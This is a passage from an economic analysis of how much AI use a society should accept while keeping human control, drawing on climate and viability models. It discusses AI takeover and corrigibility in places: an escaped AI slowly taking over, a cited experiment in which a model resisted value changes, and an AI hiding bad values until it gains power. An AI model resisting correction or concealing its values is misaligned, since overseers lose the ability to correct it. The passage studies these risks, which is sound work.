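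Another reply limits the risk to each individual. Courts will convict some innocent people, but the chance that any particular innocent person goes to prison is small. Huemer shows that such a limit can lead to horrifying choices. Suppose the limit is 10%, and a soldier can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian or by destroying one of ten cities, picked at random, with a million innocent people in each. The limit permits destroying the city, because nobody's risk exceeds 10%, but forbids shooting the man. Likewise, it would permit taking all political power from a random tenth of humanity but forbid a 10.1% chance of taking it from one person.

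Some defenders invoke the doctrine of double effect, which treats harm that people intend as worse than harm they merely foresee. They argue that people can know what they intend even when they don't know what their actions will cause. Jackson and Smith doubt that people can be certain even of their own intentions. A simpler objection for AI policy is that a planner who deploys AI for growth doesn't intend to reduce human control, so a ban on intended losses of control would almost never apply.

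A more technical reply changes the decision theory. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* uses utilities with a built-in priority to formulate a rule of caution about severe environmental harms, such as catastrophic climate change. In the simplest version, each outcome gets one number for control and one for consumption. The planner averages each number across outcomes and chooses the option with the higher average for control, using consumption only to break ties. This gives consistent choices without a single welfare score, and the adding-up problem disappears because there is no threshold. But the planner still chooses 90.1% with no growth over 90.0% with a 50-fold gain, so this version answers the objection that the priority is inconsistent but not the objection that it is absurd.

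Defenders could also point out that nobody can estimate the chance of keeping control to a tenth of a percentage point. If the estimate for both policies is somewhere between 80% and 95%, the planner could treat them as tied and choose the one with higher growth. This works only while estimates are poor, because better forecasts would make ties rarer, and consumption would again stop affecting the decision.

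Huemer would give up absolute priority. If certainly violating a reason has weight W, a probability p of violating it has weight p × W. A 0.9% chance of losing all control then has weight 0.009ω, and ten such steps together have weight 0.086ω, with no point at which the verdict suddenly changes. People can still make ω very large. This is the control weight again, and it handles small risks better than any of the absolute rules.

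### Rankings written for AI systems

Few growth models contain such a strict ranking, but designers of AI systems have written rankings like it. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for the company's own models. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the code puts predictable safety and control ahead of all-purpose superintelligence and unchecked autonomy, and that it has red lines neither users nor operators can override. For example, models may not assist cyberattacks or resist shutdown by authorised people. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) adds that a model must regard any violation of the code as a failure. This rule is meant to stop the model from taking dangerous measures to complete a task.

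This ranking avoids the trap of T = 0 because its top requirements are mostly yes-or-no conditions. A model fixing a spreadsheet can fully satisfy them, so how well it fixes the spreadsheet still matters. Rawls thought a first principle should set definite, achievable requirements like these. Risk remains a problem, since some ordinary programming help has a small chance of assisting a cyberattack, and a model with zero tolerance for that risk would have to refuse to give it.

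A corrigible agent lets people correct it or switch it off. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an AI agent five separate objectives, in order of priority: defer to people, preserve their access to the off switch, tell the truth, avoid large side effects and do its task. Nayebi combines these into one score by weighting each objective much more heavily than the next.

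That doesn't contradict Debreu, because large weights can have the same effect as a strict ranking when the lower goals have a maximum and very small losses on the higher ones don't matter. In Jones's model with γ = 2, even infinite consumption adds only 1 to today's utility. A control weight just above 100 therefore makes any certain loss of 0.01 or more of today's control worse than any gain in consumption. With log utility, no finite weight can do this, because utility from consumption has no maximum. The bound on the task reward in Nayebi's design is therefore important.

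Weights of this size also give sensible results for small risks. With γ = 2 and ω = 100, an extra 0.1% chance of losing all control lowers utility by 0.1, while a 50-fold rise in consumption raises it by 0.98. The planner therefore accepts the 90.0% chance of keeping control, but would refuse the same rise in consumption if the extra risk were above about 1%.

Nayebi proves that the agent is exactly corrigible in a one-round game in which a person may switch it off and neither side sees everything. For agents that act over many steps and create copies of themselves, the proof gives an upper limit on the probability of a safety violation, even when the agent has learned its objectives imperfectly. The limit is above zero, so society would still have to add up the risks from all the agents it runs. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent modified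 by attackers will ever stop being corrigible, although this can be checked over a limited period.

Both rankings govern how an AI system behaves once people have given it a job, but they don't limit how many jobs people give it. A society could use only AI systems that obey every shutdown order and still let h fall close to zero, if people kept handing over decisions and never ordered a shutdown.

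## What if the loss of control is ruled out by a constraint?

With a control floor, the planner maximises expected welfare as Jones defines it but rejects every plan that would let human control, h, fall below a set level.

If each year of AI use removes 2% of today's control, a floor F allows (1 − F)/0.02 years of deployment. If each year removes 5% of the control that remains, the limit is −log(F)/0.05. Welfare in Jones's model keeps rising until T = 40, so the planner goes to the limit or to 40 years, whichever comes first:

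| Control floor | Steady loss: T | Welfare | Slowing loss: T | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 6.70 | 40 | 6.70 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 6.70 | 32.2 | 6.68 |
| 0.25 | 37.5 | 6.70 | 27.7 | 6.65 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 6.62 | 13.9 | 6.43 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 6.33 | 4.5 | 6.16 |

With steady loss, a floor on h of 0.2 or lower doesn't bind, meaning it doesn't change the planner's choice. The planner stops at T = 40 anyway, when h is exactly 0.2. With slowing loss, h is 0.135 at T = 40, so any floor above 0.135 binds.

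Moderate floors on h lower welfare only slightly here. With steady loss of control, a floor of 0.5 lowers expected welfare by about 1% and cuts the extinction risk from 33% to 22%. At γ = 2, where extra consumption loses its value faster, the planner stops after 4.5 years with h at 0.91, so even a floor of 0.9 doesn't lower welfare.

A floor on control helps most where control has a tipping point. On the curve based on Battu's model, h falls to about 0.52 as deployment approaches 35 years, then drops abruptly to zero. Without a floor, Jones's planner would continue to 40 years, giving up all the remaining control to raise welfare from 6.69 to 6.70. Any floor between 0 and 0.52 stops deployment just short of 35 years, so its exact level within that range hardly matters.

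### What the last bit of the floor costs

The shadow price of a constraint is the welfare gained by relaxing it by one unit. With steady loss and a floor of 0.5, the planner stops at T = 25, where another year of AI use would still add 0.0117 to welfare. Lowering the floor by 0.01 allows another half-year of use, which adds 0.0058. The shadow price is therefore 0.58 per unit of h.

This shadow price holds only for small changes in the floor. Lowering the floor from 0.5 to 0.2 adds just 0.08, because the shadow price falls to zero along the way.

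People can use the shadow price to check a floor they chose on other grounds. Setting the floor at 0.50 instead of 0.49 lowers the objective by 0.0058, about as much as an immediate 0.1% risk of extinction would. Someone who thinks a hundredth of humanity's control is worth less than that should lower the floor, or raise it if they think it is worth much more.

With slowing loss, the shadow price rises and then falls as the floor gets lower. It is 0.85 at a floor of 0.8, 0.91 at 0.5 and 0.74 at 0.25. Each further year of use is worth less, but each hundredth of control given up allows more use, from about 0.2 years near h = 1 to 0.8 years at h = 0.25.

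With a floor on control, faster growth raises the shadow price without changing what the planner does. If AI makes the economy grow at 20% per year of use instead of 10%, a planner without a floor would go to T = 70. A planner with a floor of 0.5 still stops at T = 25, but the shadow price rises from 0.58 to 3.5. A planner with a control weight can instead jump from no AI use to a great deal as growth rises. The floor's stability may appeal to people who distrust forecasts of AI-driven growth, though people who trust those forecasts will notice the sixfold increase in the shadow price.

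### Spending control like oil

In a dynamic model, a planner facing a floor on h also has to decide when to use the permitted amount of AI. If lost control never returns, the gap between h and the floor is a nonrenewable resource, like oil. With a floor of 0.5 and steady loss, the gap allows 25 years' worth of AI use, and using more now leaves less for later.

The economist Harold Hotelling worked out in 1931 how the owner of such a resource should spread its use over time. Suppose the planner can use a little control this year or save it. With a discount rate of 2%, a benefit 35 years from now counts half as much as one today, so the planner should save more if the control would be worth more than twice as much then, and use more now if it would be worth less than that. The planner has the right balance when the value of the last unit used rises at the discount rate, doubling about every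 35 years. This is Hotelling's rule, and the rising value is the shadow price of the floor.

The price rises faster in dollars, because richer people will pay more dollars for the same gain in welfare. It rises at the interest rate, which under log utility is the discount rate plus the growth rate of consumption. If consumption grew at 10% a year, the dollar price of control would rise at 12% a year and double in less than six years.

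Climate economists use the same rule for carbon budgets, which limit total emissions from now on. In *Economics of carbon-dioxide abatement under an exogenous constraint on cumulative emissions* (2018), the carbon tax that meets a budget at the lowest cost rises at the interest rate, provided that emissions do no damage before the budget runs out and people don't get better at cutting them. If emissions do damage before then, the tax should start higher and rise more slowly. It should also rise more slowly if people learn to cut emissions better. If people learn to keep control by practising restraint, a charge on lost control should likewise rise more slowly than Hotelling's rule implies.

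A planner might want a floor and also value control above it. *The safe carbon budget* (van der Ploeg, 2018) handles the equivalent case for carbon by adding two prices together. One covers the damage from each tonne of carbon and grows with the world economy, while the other covers the scarcity of the remaining budget and grows at the interest rate. For control, the charge for a permanent loss was 50 at ω = 1 and a 2% discount rate. If the scarcity price starts at 10, the total charge is 60 today, 70 after 35 years and 90 after 70 years.

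Models of climate policy often break Hotelling's rule. Gollier (2024), in *The cost-efficiency carbon pricing puzzle*, points out that in many of them carbon prices rise by more than 7% a year after inflation, which would be a very large return for anyone holding emission permits. His explanation is that cutting emissions will probably cost most in futures where people are rich, which justifies doing less now. The same could apply to AI, since restraint forgoes the most growth in futures where AI has made everyone rich.

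If control recovers over time, it is like an oil field that refills. Control lost early has more time to recover before society nears the floor, so the shadow price of control starts lower and rises at the discount rate plus the recovery rate. With 5% recovery, it rises 7% a year and doubles every ten years. Society can also keep using AI after it reaches the floor. At h = 0.5, control recovers by 0.025 a year, which is enough to offset 1.25 years' worth of AI use every calendar year, indefinitely. The floor then limits how fast people can deploy AI, but not how much they can use in total.

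### Why deployment has to stop before the floor

So far the planner could stop the moment h reached the floor. A real society can't stop that quickly, because hospitals and ministries that have run on AI for a decade no longer have the staff to run without it.

The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed viability theory for this type of problem. It identifies the starting points from which at least one policy keeps a system within its limits for ever, rather than looking for the best path. These points form the viability kernel, which can be much smaller than the set of states that meet the limits today. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) computes the kernel for a lake beside a farm. From any state outside the kernel, even the most severe policy can't keep both within their limits.

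*Anti-Pollution Tax Policy* (Aubin, 1993) shows how momentum shrinks the kernel. A polluting industry has to produce enough to meet people's basic needs but not so much that pollution passes a limit, and an agency slows its growth with a tax. If the agency can raise the tax instantly by any amount, it can wait until production hits the limit. If the tax can rise only at a certain speed, the agency has to start earlier, at a point that depends on how high the tax already is, and then raise it as fast as it can. If it starts any later, production will pass the limit whatever the agency does.

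Suppose AI use has similar momentum, and a society can cut it at a rate of only 10% a year. A society that uses one year's worth of AI per calendar year will then use another 1/0.10 = 10 years' worth after it starts cutting. With steady loss and a floor of 0.5, which allows 25 years' worth in total, people have to act well in advance:

| AI use per calendar year | Use still to come once cuts begin | Cuts have to begin after | h at that time |
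|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 years' worth | 5 | 40 calendar years | 0.6 |
| 1 year's worth | 10 | 15 calendar years | 0.7 |
| 2 years' worth | 20 | 2.5 calendar years | 0.9 |
| 2.5 years' worth | 25 | At once | 1.0 |

If the society makes more than 2.5 years' worth of progress per calendar year, it will fall below the floor even though it still has all of today's control. Speed makes no difference in Jones's simple model, but once momentum is included, it determines whether people can stay above the floor at all.

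Governments may well act too late. Aubin assumes that regulators leave a policy unchanged until the system is about to break its limits, and he uses this to explain why pollution taxes tend to rise suddenly and at the last moment. In *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory*, Aubin (1982) describes two ways to save a system that has reached its limit and is still moving outwards. People can find a new policy that pushes it back or loosen the limit. He also observes that a system becomes more robust the further it is from the boundary, which is a reason to aim above the floor even though doing so adds nothing to welfare as Jones defines it.

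Infrequent decisions call for an extra margin. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) models an ecosystem in discrete steps, with minimum stocks and minimum catches as the limits. Checking only what happens at the boundary is not enough in this case, because a stock can cross it between two steps. Similarly, a society using two years' worth of AI per calendar year could find h at 0.51 in one annual review and at 0.47 in the next.

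### A cap on the chance of losing control

People could also lose control in a single event instead of gradually. Suppose each year of AI use carries a 0.5% chance of permanent disempowerment. Requiring a minimum level of h is then useless, because any AI use might breach it. The planner can instead cap the total probability of a breach, as Gan does for the monthly risk of losing control.

After T years of use, the chance of permanent disempowerment is 1 − exp(−0.005T). Capping this chance at 1% allows 2 years of use, a cap of 5% allows 10, and a cap of 10% allows 21. Caps above 18% don't bind, because the risk at T = 40 is 18%.

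These caps leave out extinction, so a planner who insists on no more than a 1% risk of disempowerment still accepts a 2% risk of extinction from the same two years of use. That is strange, because extinction also ends human control. If the cap covers both risks, the combined hazard is 1.5% per year of use. A 1% cap then allows eight months of use, and a 10% cap allows seven years.

How much a stricter cap matters depends on the type of uncertainty. Van der Ploeg computes how much carbon dioxide the world could emit from 2015 onwards while keeping warming below 2°C with a given probability. The unknown is how strongly the climate responds to emissions. The rate at which AI use erodes control might be uncertain in the same way. The table applies his distribution to it, with an average of 2% a year and a floor of 0.5, and compares the result with a fresh 0.5% risk of disempowerment from each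 year of use:

| Accepted chance of a breach | Carbon budget (billion tonnes of CO₂) | AI use, erosion rate unknown | AI use, fresh risk each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1,228 | 23 years | 40 years |
| 10% | 994 | 19 years | 21 years |
| 1% | 766 | 14 years | 2 years |

Tightening the cap from 10% to 1% cuts the carbon budget by 23%, but it cuts AI use by 90% if every year brings a fresh risk, because the permitted use is then almost proportional to the cap. An unknown erosion rate, by contrast, is drawn only once, and moderate caution guards against most of its possible values.

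The comparison is too favorable to AI, because scientists know far more about how the climate responds to carbon than anyone knows about how control erodes. If the distribution's spread (σ) were four times as large, a 1% tolerance would allow 4 years of use instead of 14.

A probability cap must cover the whole course of AI use, including risks that people have already survived. Otherwise, a society that recalculated its 10% cap after 21 safe years could use AI for another 21 years, then 21 more. The cap also treats all breaches alike, so a 5% chance of control falling to 0.49 counts as much as a 5% chance of losing all control.

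### When no plan meets the constraint

A constraint can be impossible to satisfy. *Feedback, Dynamics, and Optimal Control in Climate Economics* (2018) adds temperature limits to Nordhaus's climate model, DICE. Some policy could keep warming below 2°C in the 2013 version of DICE, but none can in the 2016 version. The lowest limit the paper found feasible was 2.36°C. If the limit is set at 2°C, the model produces no plan, not even the one that would come closest to meeting it.

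Plans become extreme when a constraint can only just be met. In one run with a 3°C limit and a cap on how quickly emission cuts can expand, the best plan was to stop almost all investment for several years to shrink the economy. A control floor that people can only just meet could require similar sacrifices.

A planner that gives control priority up to a threshold can still choose a policy when none meets the threshold. If every available policy carries more than a 5% risk of disempowerment, a constraint set at 5% rejects them all, while this planner chooses the one with the lowest risk. As with any absolute priority, even a tiny difference in risk outweighs any difference in consumption among policies that exceed the threshold.

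With a constraint, people have to decide separately what to do if they can't meet it. Suppose h has fallen to 0.45, the floor is 0.5, and lost control never comes back. A planner who puts control first whenever h is below 0.5 would use no more AI. One who lowers the floor to 0.25 would use another ten years' worth. One who drops the floor and follows Jones's rule from today's consumption would use forty years' worth, and people would have no control left after 22.5 years' worth. It would be much better to choose among these responses in advance than during a crisis.

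If control can recover, a more sensible rule is to require a return to the floor by some date. Viability theory covers this case too. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) covers both the states from which some policy reaches a target region in finite time and those from which the system can stay within its limits. At a recovery rate of 5% a year, a society that stopped using AI at h = 0.45 would be back at 0.5 in about two years.

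### Breaching the floor to protect control later

Suppose an AI system has escaped its owners and is slowly taking over. If people never let their own use of AI push h below 0.5, the escaped system eventually lowers h to 0.2 permanently. If they instead hand their defences to AI systems they trust, h falls to 0.4 for ten years and then returns to 0.6. A constraint that h stay at or above 0.5 at every date rules out both plans.

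One solution is to minimise the total shortfall. Handing over the defences puts society 0.1 below the floor for ten years, a total of 1. Respecting the floor now eventually leaves society 0.3 below it every year, which adds up to more than 1 within four years of the shortfall starting. On this view, people should breach the floor now.

The philosopher Robert Nozick rejected this way of thinking about rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), calling it a "utilitarianism of rights". He argued that rights are side constraints, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of fewer rights violations. In an example from Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Fall 2019* (2019), a sheriff can execute one innocent person to prevent a riot that would kill ten. Minimising innocent deaths would require the execution, but Nozick holds that the sheriff may not carry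 it out. As the lecture notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy 33* explain, the sheriff faces no conflict of duties, because the constraint forbids killing but doesn't require anyone to prevent killings by others. Read this way, the floor forbids people from giving up control themselves, so they may not hand over their defences even if an escaped AI will later take much more from them.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen replied in 1982 with a case retold in the University of Virginia's *Nozick on Rights* (2019). Ten racist thugs are on their way to beat up Ali. Donna could warn him, but she can only find out where he is by breaking into a house and reading a note. A strict side constraint would forbid the break-in, and Ali would be beaten. Sen thinks rights violations should count as bad outcomes that people have reason to prevent, so that Donna can weigh a small violation against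 a much worse one.

Sen's view fits the control floor better than Nozick's. Nozick bases side constraints on the separateness of persons. He says of someone used for other people's ends that "his is the only life he has" (quoted in Essential Scholars, 2022). The sheriff's victim gets nothing in return for dying. People who give up some control for ten years and then get it back are more like a patient who agrees to an operation. Their consent matters too, because Nozick's constraints forbid using people without it. His argument has more force when the people who lose control won't live to benefit, or when a government imposes the loss on a minority.

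Nozick's argument may also prove less than he wanted. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) argues that he slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". People's separateness might give us a strong but not absolute reason to avoid trading away their control.

There is still a practical case for a strict floor. Whoever runs the emergency has an interest in prolonging it, and people may be unable to raise their control from 0.4 back to 0.6. An exception would be much safer if people outside the emergency command could end it, and if someone had tested the procedure for restoring control before the handover.

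### Letting people sell some kinds of control

A society could also protect some kinds of control and leave others to the market. In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) adds this possibility to the First Fundamental Theorem of Welfare Economics. According to the standard theorem, a competitive market under ideal conditions leaves no way to make one person better off without making someone else worse off.

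In Perrier's version, a person's welfare depends on goods, on rights that affect their autonomy, and on public institutions. People can trade priced rights, but not assigned rights, which belong to particular people, or protected rights, which institutions guarantee. When Perrier asks whether everyone could do better, he holds assigned and protected rights fixed, so no gain in consumption can justify changing them.

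The proof follows the classic one. If some other outcome were better for one person and no worse for anyone else, its goods and priced rights would cost more in total than what people have now, because otherwise people would already have bought them. But at market prices, no outcome the economy can produce costs more in total than the present one, so the economy can't produce such an improvement.

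Perrier lists conditions that advanced AI could easily break. For example, an AI shopping agent may pursue a flawed version of its owner's wishes. In well-behaved cases, this lowers the owner's welfare by at most twice the largest error in the agent's valuations. If no valuation is off by more than 3 units, the owner loses at most 6. A company may use AI to shape what people want without paying for the harm or facing any regulation. Buyers may also be unable to tell genuine products from fraudulent ones. Markets can still clear in all these cases, but the theorem no longer guarantees a good result.

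There is a strong case for protecting collective control. Suppose citizens could sell their votes to a company that lets its AI cast them. One vote almost never decides an election, so each citizen might sell for a few dollars and feel better off. If most of them sold, the AI would run the country. Each sale harms all the other citizens, and the price of a vote doesn't include that harm. A person's right to choose their own software or doctor is different, because selling it mainly affects the seller.

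Perrier holds rights fixed at their present level, however low, which isn't quite the same as setting a floor on control. An economy in which people had almost no protected rights could still pass his test. He acknowledges that an outcome can be efficient under one set of institutions yet worse for people than an outcome another set would allow. The theorem also describes a single moment, without growth or erosion, and Perrier leaves it to future work to show that a market outcome meeting all his conditions exists.

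### Is every floor arbitrary?

The usual objection to a floor is that nobody can say why it should be 0.5 rather than 0.4 or 0.6. Climate policy has faced this objection for years. When DICE maximises welfare without a temperature limit, the planet warms by 3 to 4°C, partly because 2°C of warming costs 0.9% of output in the model. Adding a hard limit at 2°C implies that exceeding it by a fraction of a degree would be infinitely costly, which is hard to justify on economic grounds. *Carbon pricing under uncertainty* accepts that a price derived from such a limit is "not welfare based" and calls the approach pragmatic.

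A hard limit on the loss of control would be justified if control has a tipping point that the model leaves out, but nobody knows whether it has one or where it would be.

Van der Ploeg offers a more practical defence. The carbon budget depends only on the highest acceptable warming, the uncertainty about the climate and the accepted risk of overshooting, so countries that disagree about how much future generations should count can still agree on a budget and argue about the timing later. A control floor has the same advantage, since people can agree on it without agreeing on γ or on the value of control. But much of their disagreement may shift to how high the floor should be.

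The choice of floor matters more when society is already close to it. Similarly, tightening the temperature target from 2 to 1.5°C cuts the carbon budget by 69% at a one-in-three risk of overshooting, because most of the allowed warming had already happened by 2015. If society still has all of today's control, raising the floor from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts permitted AI use by a fifth, from 25 to 20 years. If control has already fallen to 0.65, the same change cuts permitted use by two-thirds, from 7.5 to 2.5 years. People will therefore find it easiest to agree on a floor while they are still far above it.

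Conservation policy offers a precedent for a less rigid constraint. In 1952 the economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a safe minimum standard, under which society keeps enough of a species or habitat to avoid losing it irreversibly. Richard Bishop, another economist, added in 1978 that society should do so unless the cost is unacceptably large. This exception makes the standard less arbitrary, because society has to reconsider a limit when its cost is high. For a control floor, the shadow price could trigger that review. With steady loss and a floor of 0.5, the shadow price is 0.58 at 10% growth, and few people would reconsider the floor. At 20% growth it rises to 3.5, and a society might reasonably ask whether it set the floor at the right level.

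## What if control matters only because it lets people correct mistakes?

Human control may matter only as a way to correct mistakes. On this view, people deciding nothing isn't bad in itself, but it leaves nobody able to step in when something goes wrong. The model specification in *SIGMA* (2026), a document on how an AI should behave, argues that training may give an AI mistaken beliefs or flawed values without the AI being aware of it, so people need enough control to find and fix the problem before it spreads. Control would also protect against ordinary errors, and against values that seem right today but that later generations would reject.

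### Control in the hazard rate

To model this view, we can leave control out of welfare and let it lower the risk of extinction instead. Suppose the risk per year of AI use is 1% while people have all of today's control and 3% once they have none:

hazard = 0.01 + 0.02(1 − h).

With steady loss at 2% a year, each year of use raises the hazard by 0.04 percentage points. The hazards over T years add up to 0.01T + 0.0002T², so the planner maximises

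exp(−0.01T − 0.0002T²) · (6 + 0.1T).

The best T falls from 40 to about 10.5. People then keep 79% of today's control, and the total risk of extinction is 12% instead of 33%.

Jones's rule still holds, but g/δ now falls as control erodes, so the value of a year of life, v, equals g/δ at about 7 instead of 10. A planner who overlooked this and continued to T = 40 would run a 51% risk of extinction. Expected welfare would be 4.87, well below the 6 that people have without AI.

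The shape of the loss matters too:

| How control is lost | Best T | Control left | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady loss | 10.5 | 0.79 | 12% |
| Slowing loss | 6 | 0.74 | 7% |
| Tipping point | 20 | 0.88 | 20% |

On all three curves, the planner uses AI for far less than Jones's 40 years. When control was a term in welfare, a loss of control that slowed over time could make the planner deploy slightly more AI. Here, low control makes each further year of use more dangerous, so the planner stops early. On the curve with a tipping point, the planner stops 15 years before reaching it.

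Better safeguards let society use more AI. If each year of use removed 1% of today's control instead of 2%, the best T would rise from 10.5 to 16. At γ = 2, where extra consumption soon loses its value, the link between control and risk has a smaller effect, lowering the best T only from 4.5 to 3.4.

These figures assume that the danger ends when AI use does, even for a society that has lost control. That is too optimistic if people also need control to handle later mistakes. Suppose the survivors face a lasting hazard proportional to the control they have lost, up to 0.2% a year if they have lost all of it. With a 2% discount rate, the best T drops from 10.5 to 7. If the lasting hazard could reach about 0.7% a year, the planner wouldn't use AI at all.

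### What it is worth to be able to change course

Suppose people can let an AI take over some decisions for two periods. In each period they gain 1 if its values are good and lose 3 if its values are bad. The chance of bad values is 20%, and people find out which it is after the first period.

| Policy | Total if values are good | Total if values are bad | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over permanently now | 2 | −6 | 0.4 |
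| Wait, then hand over only if values are good | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Hand over now, take back if values are bad | 2 | −3 | 1.0 |

Never using the AI has a value of zero. Handing the decisions over permanently is better, and waiting is better still. Being able to take the decisions back adds another 0.2, or 0.6 for people who cannot wait.

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) developed this idea for wild land that a developer could permanently destroy. A planner who expects to learn more about the land's value should require a larger gain before developing it, even if the planner is not risk-averse. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines the value of waiting as the gain over the best immediate commitment. In the example, that is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

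This value requires uncertainty, an irreversible choice and a chance to learn. If people learned nothing in the first period, they would only lose a period's expected gain of 0.2 by waiting.

Option value can also be small in practice. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified some extra conservation, but much less than properly valuing the forests' benefits to the rest of the world did. For AI, better estimates of the hazard might likewise change the best policy more than calculating option value precisely would.

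### Adopting a technology that might be dangerous

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extend the two-period logic to a whole economy over many years. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors using the new technology can't switch back, and they keep causing damage in proportion to how advanced the technology is.

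Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. In their numerical example, the chance is 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. Each quiet year therefore makes people more confident that there won't be one. A sector should switch once

extra output now > chance of a disaster this year × chance of being stuck × lasting loss if stuck.

They set the chance of being stuck at one half and let the damage range from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows at 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. Working out their formula for two growth rates of the new technology gives:

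| Years without a disaster | Belief that one is coming | Sectors that should have switched, 2.6% growth | Sectors that should have switched, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption is gradual because the sectors that would do the least damage can adopt AI first while everyone learns. It speeds up later because a planner will risk roughly twice as much lasting loss each time the chance of a disaster halves.

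After the first couple of decades, adoption should, surprisingly, be slower when growth is faster. Damage grows with the technology, so a stuck sector does more and more harm. A net loss that starts at $1 a year has a present value of $71 if it grows at 2.6% a year, and $500 if it grows at 3.8%. Faster growth also makes a short delay less important, because most of the technology's benefits then lie far in the future.

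This result applies only where the damage would exceed what the technology produces. Where the damage would be smaller, faster growth calls for faster adoption. The model also requires growth to stay below the discount rate, because total welfare would otherwise be infinite. It therefore doesn't cover growth of 10% a year with a 4% discount rate. Acemoglu and Lensman treat an extra dollar as equally valuable at any level of wealth, which leaves out the effect of γ.

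Human control enters the model as the chance that a sector can still switch back. If every sector could switch back, each would adopt the new technology as soon as it became more productive than the old one. At the lower growth rate, reducing the chance of being stuck from 50% to 25% would raise the share of sectors that should have adopted the new technology after 30 years from 29% to 73%. A society that wants to use AI quickly therefore has a strong reason to keep its old skills and institutions in working order.

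### Learning by waiting and learning by using

People in this model learn just by letting time pass. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. But some of AI's harms may show up only when people use it.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, compares the two ways of learning. In his model, using more AI in the first period makes people more likely to discover any harm before the second. Applied to the example above, his assumptions give the chance of bad values below which people should hand over all the decisions at once:

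| How people learn | They can take decisions back | They can't take decisions back |
|---|---|---|
| By waiting | 25% | 14% |
| Only by using the AI | 40% | 14% |

(These thresholds come from solving the model directly, because some formulas in the 2024 draft contain algebra slips.)

If people can learn only by using the AI and can take decisions back, they should accept a much higher chance that the AI has bad values. At 30%, the first period has a negative expected value, but what they learn is worth the loss. If they can't take decisions back, a partial handover is best when the chance is between 14% and 29%. At 20%, for example, they should hand over two-thirds of the decisions, which gives them a two-thirds chance of detecting bad values while limiting the damage.

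Gans notes that laboratory tests may miss effects that depend on how people respond to a technology. The gradual loss of human control is such an effect, and small, reversible deployments are probably the only way to measure it.

However, learning by using is a poor guide to catastrophic risks. People can't learn from their own extinction, and an AI with bad values might behave well until it has enough power to act on them. In that case, people could use it for two-thirds of decisions without discovering the problem, and its good record would make them overconfident.

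*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows both kinds of learning and assumes that nobody can scale the technology back. A company chooses how fast to expand, and it may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping expansion in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. A company that expands more slowly than the cap does no harm, because its caution also keeps society's options open. For AI, this means limiting how much deployment may grow each year and raising the limit only after good news.

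Waiting can also give researchers time to make AI safer, but this helps only if their work succeeds. In Gan's scenario, safety research has to halve the most advanced model's monthly hazard almost six times to meet his limit. A company that put all its computing power into safety research would need about 17 months to do this. If the research were half as productive, the company would need 34 months, more than the 30 he allows for the entire development period.

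Doing the safety research first and then developing the AI at the usual pace cuts the chance of losing control from 75% to 8%, even at the lowest research productivity for which the plan works. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. The scenario relies on forecasters' judgements about risk and research productivity, which nobody has measured.

### An AI that nobody can correct

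Everything so far assumes that people can act on what they learn. Growiec and Prettner consider an AI that takes over with good goals but is non-corrigible, meaning its goals don't adjust when they turn out to be wrong. They write that good goals might go bad if people discover that they misjudged what was good for them, or if the AI reinterprets its goals as it improves itself or builds a successor.

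They expect an AI to resist correction by default, because a change in its values would interfere with its current goals. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude behaved this way. The consequences could be severe even without a dramatic failure. An AI that had permanently adopted the laws of 1800, for example, would still be enforcing slavery in much of the world.

When each of the four probabilities is one half, the probability of doom is 19%, and this kind of failure accounts for a third of it. If the AI were certain to be corrigible, the probability of doom would fall to 12.5%.

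In one version of the model, economic growth slowly makes the world more dangerous. People in charge could respond by spending more on safety, but an AI with fixed values might never do so. Suppose the yearly hazard rises by 0.1 percentage points each time the logarithm of consumption rises by 1. With 30% growth, the hazard reaches 1.5% a year after 50 years, and humanity survives 72 years on average.

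The planner still accepts more risk from a non-corrigible AI than from one that is misaligned from the start. At γ = 1.5, with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the highest risk the planner accepts is 0.28% for immediate extinction and 1.24% for extinction after 50 years, because the later loss is discounted. Under log utility, the planner would accept the AI even if extinction after 50 years were certain. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has reason to question the discount rate before relying on the model's results about corrigibility.

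Corrigibility doesn't require human control in Growiec and Prettner's cornucopia scenario, where people can no longer interfere but the AI corrects its own goals as it learns. If control matters only as a way of fixing mistakes, an AI that reliably fixes its own mistakes is a perfect substitute for human control.

### If AI were known to be safe

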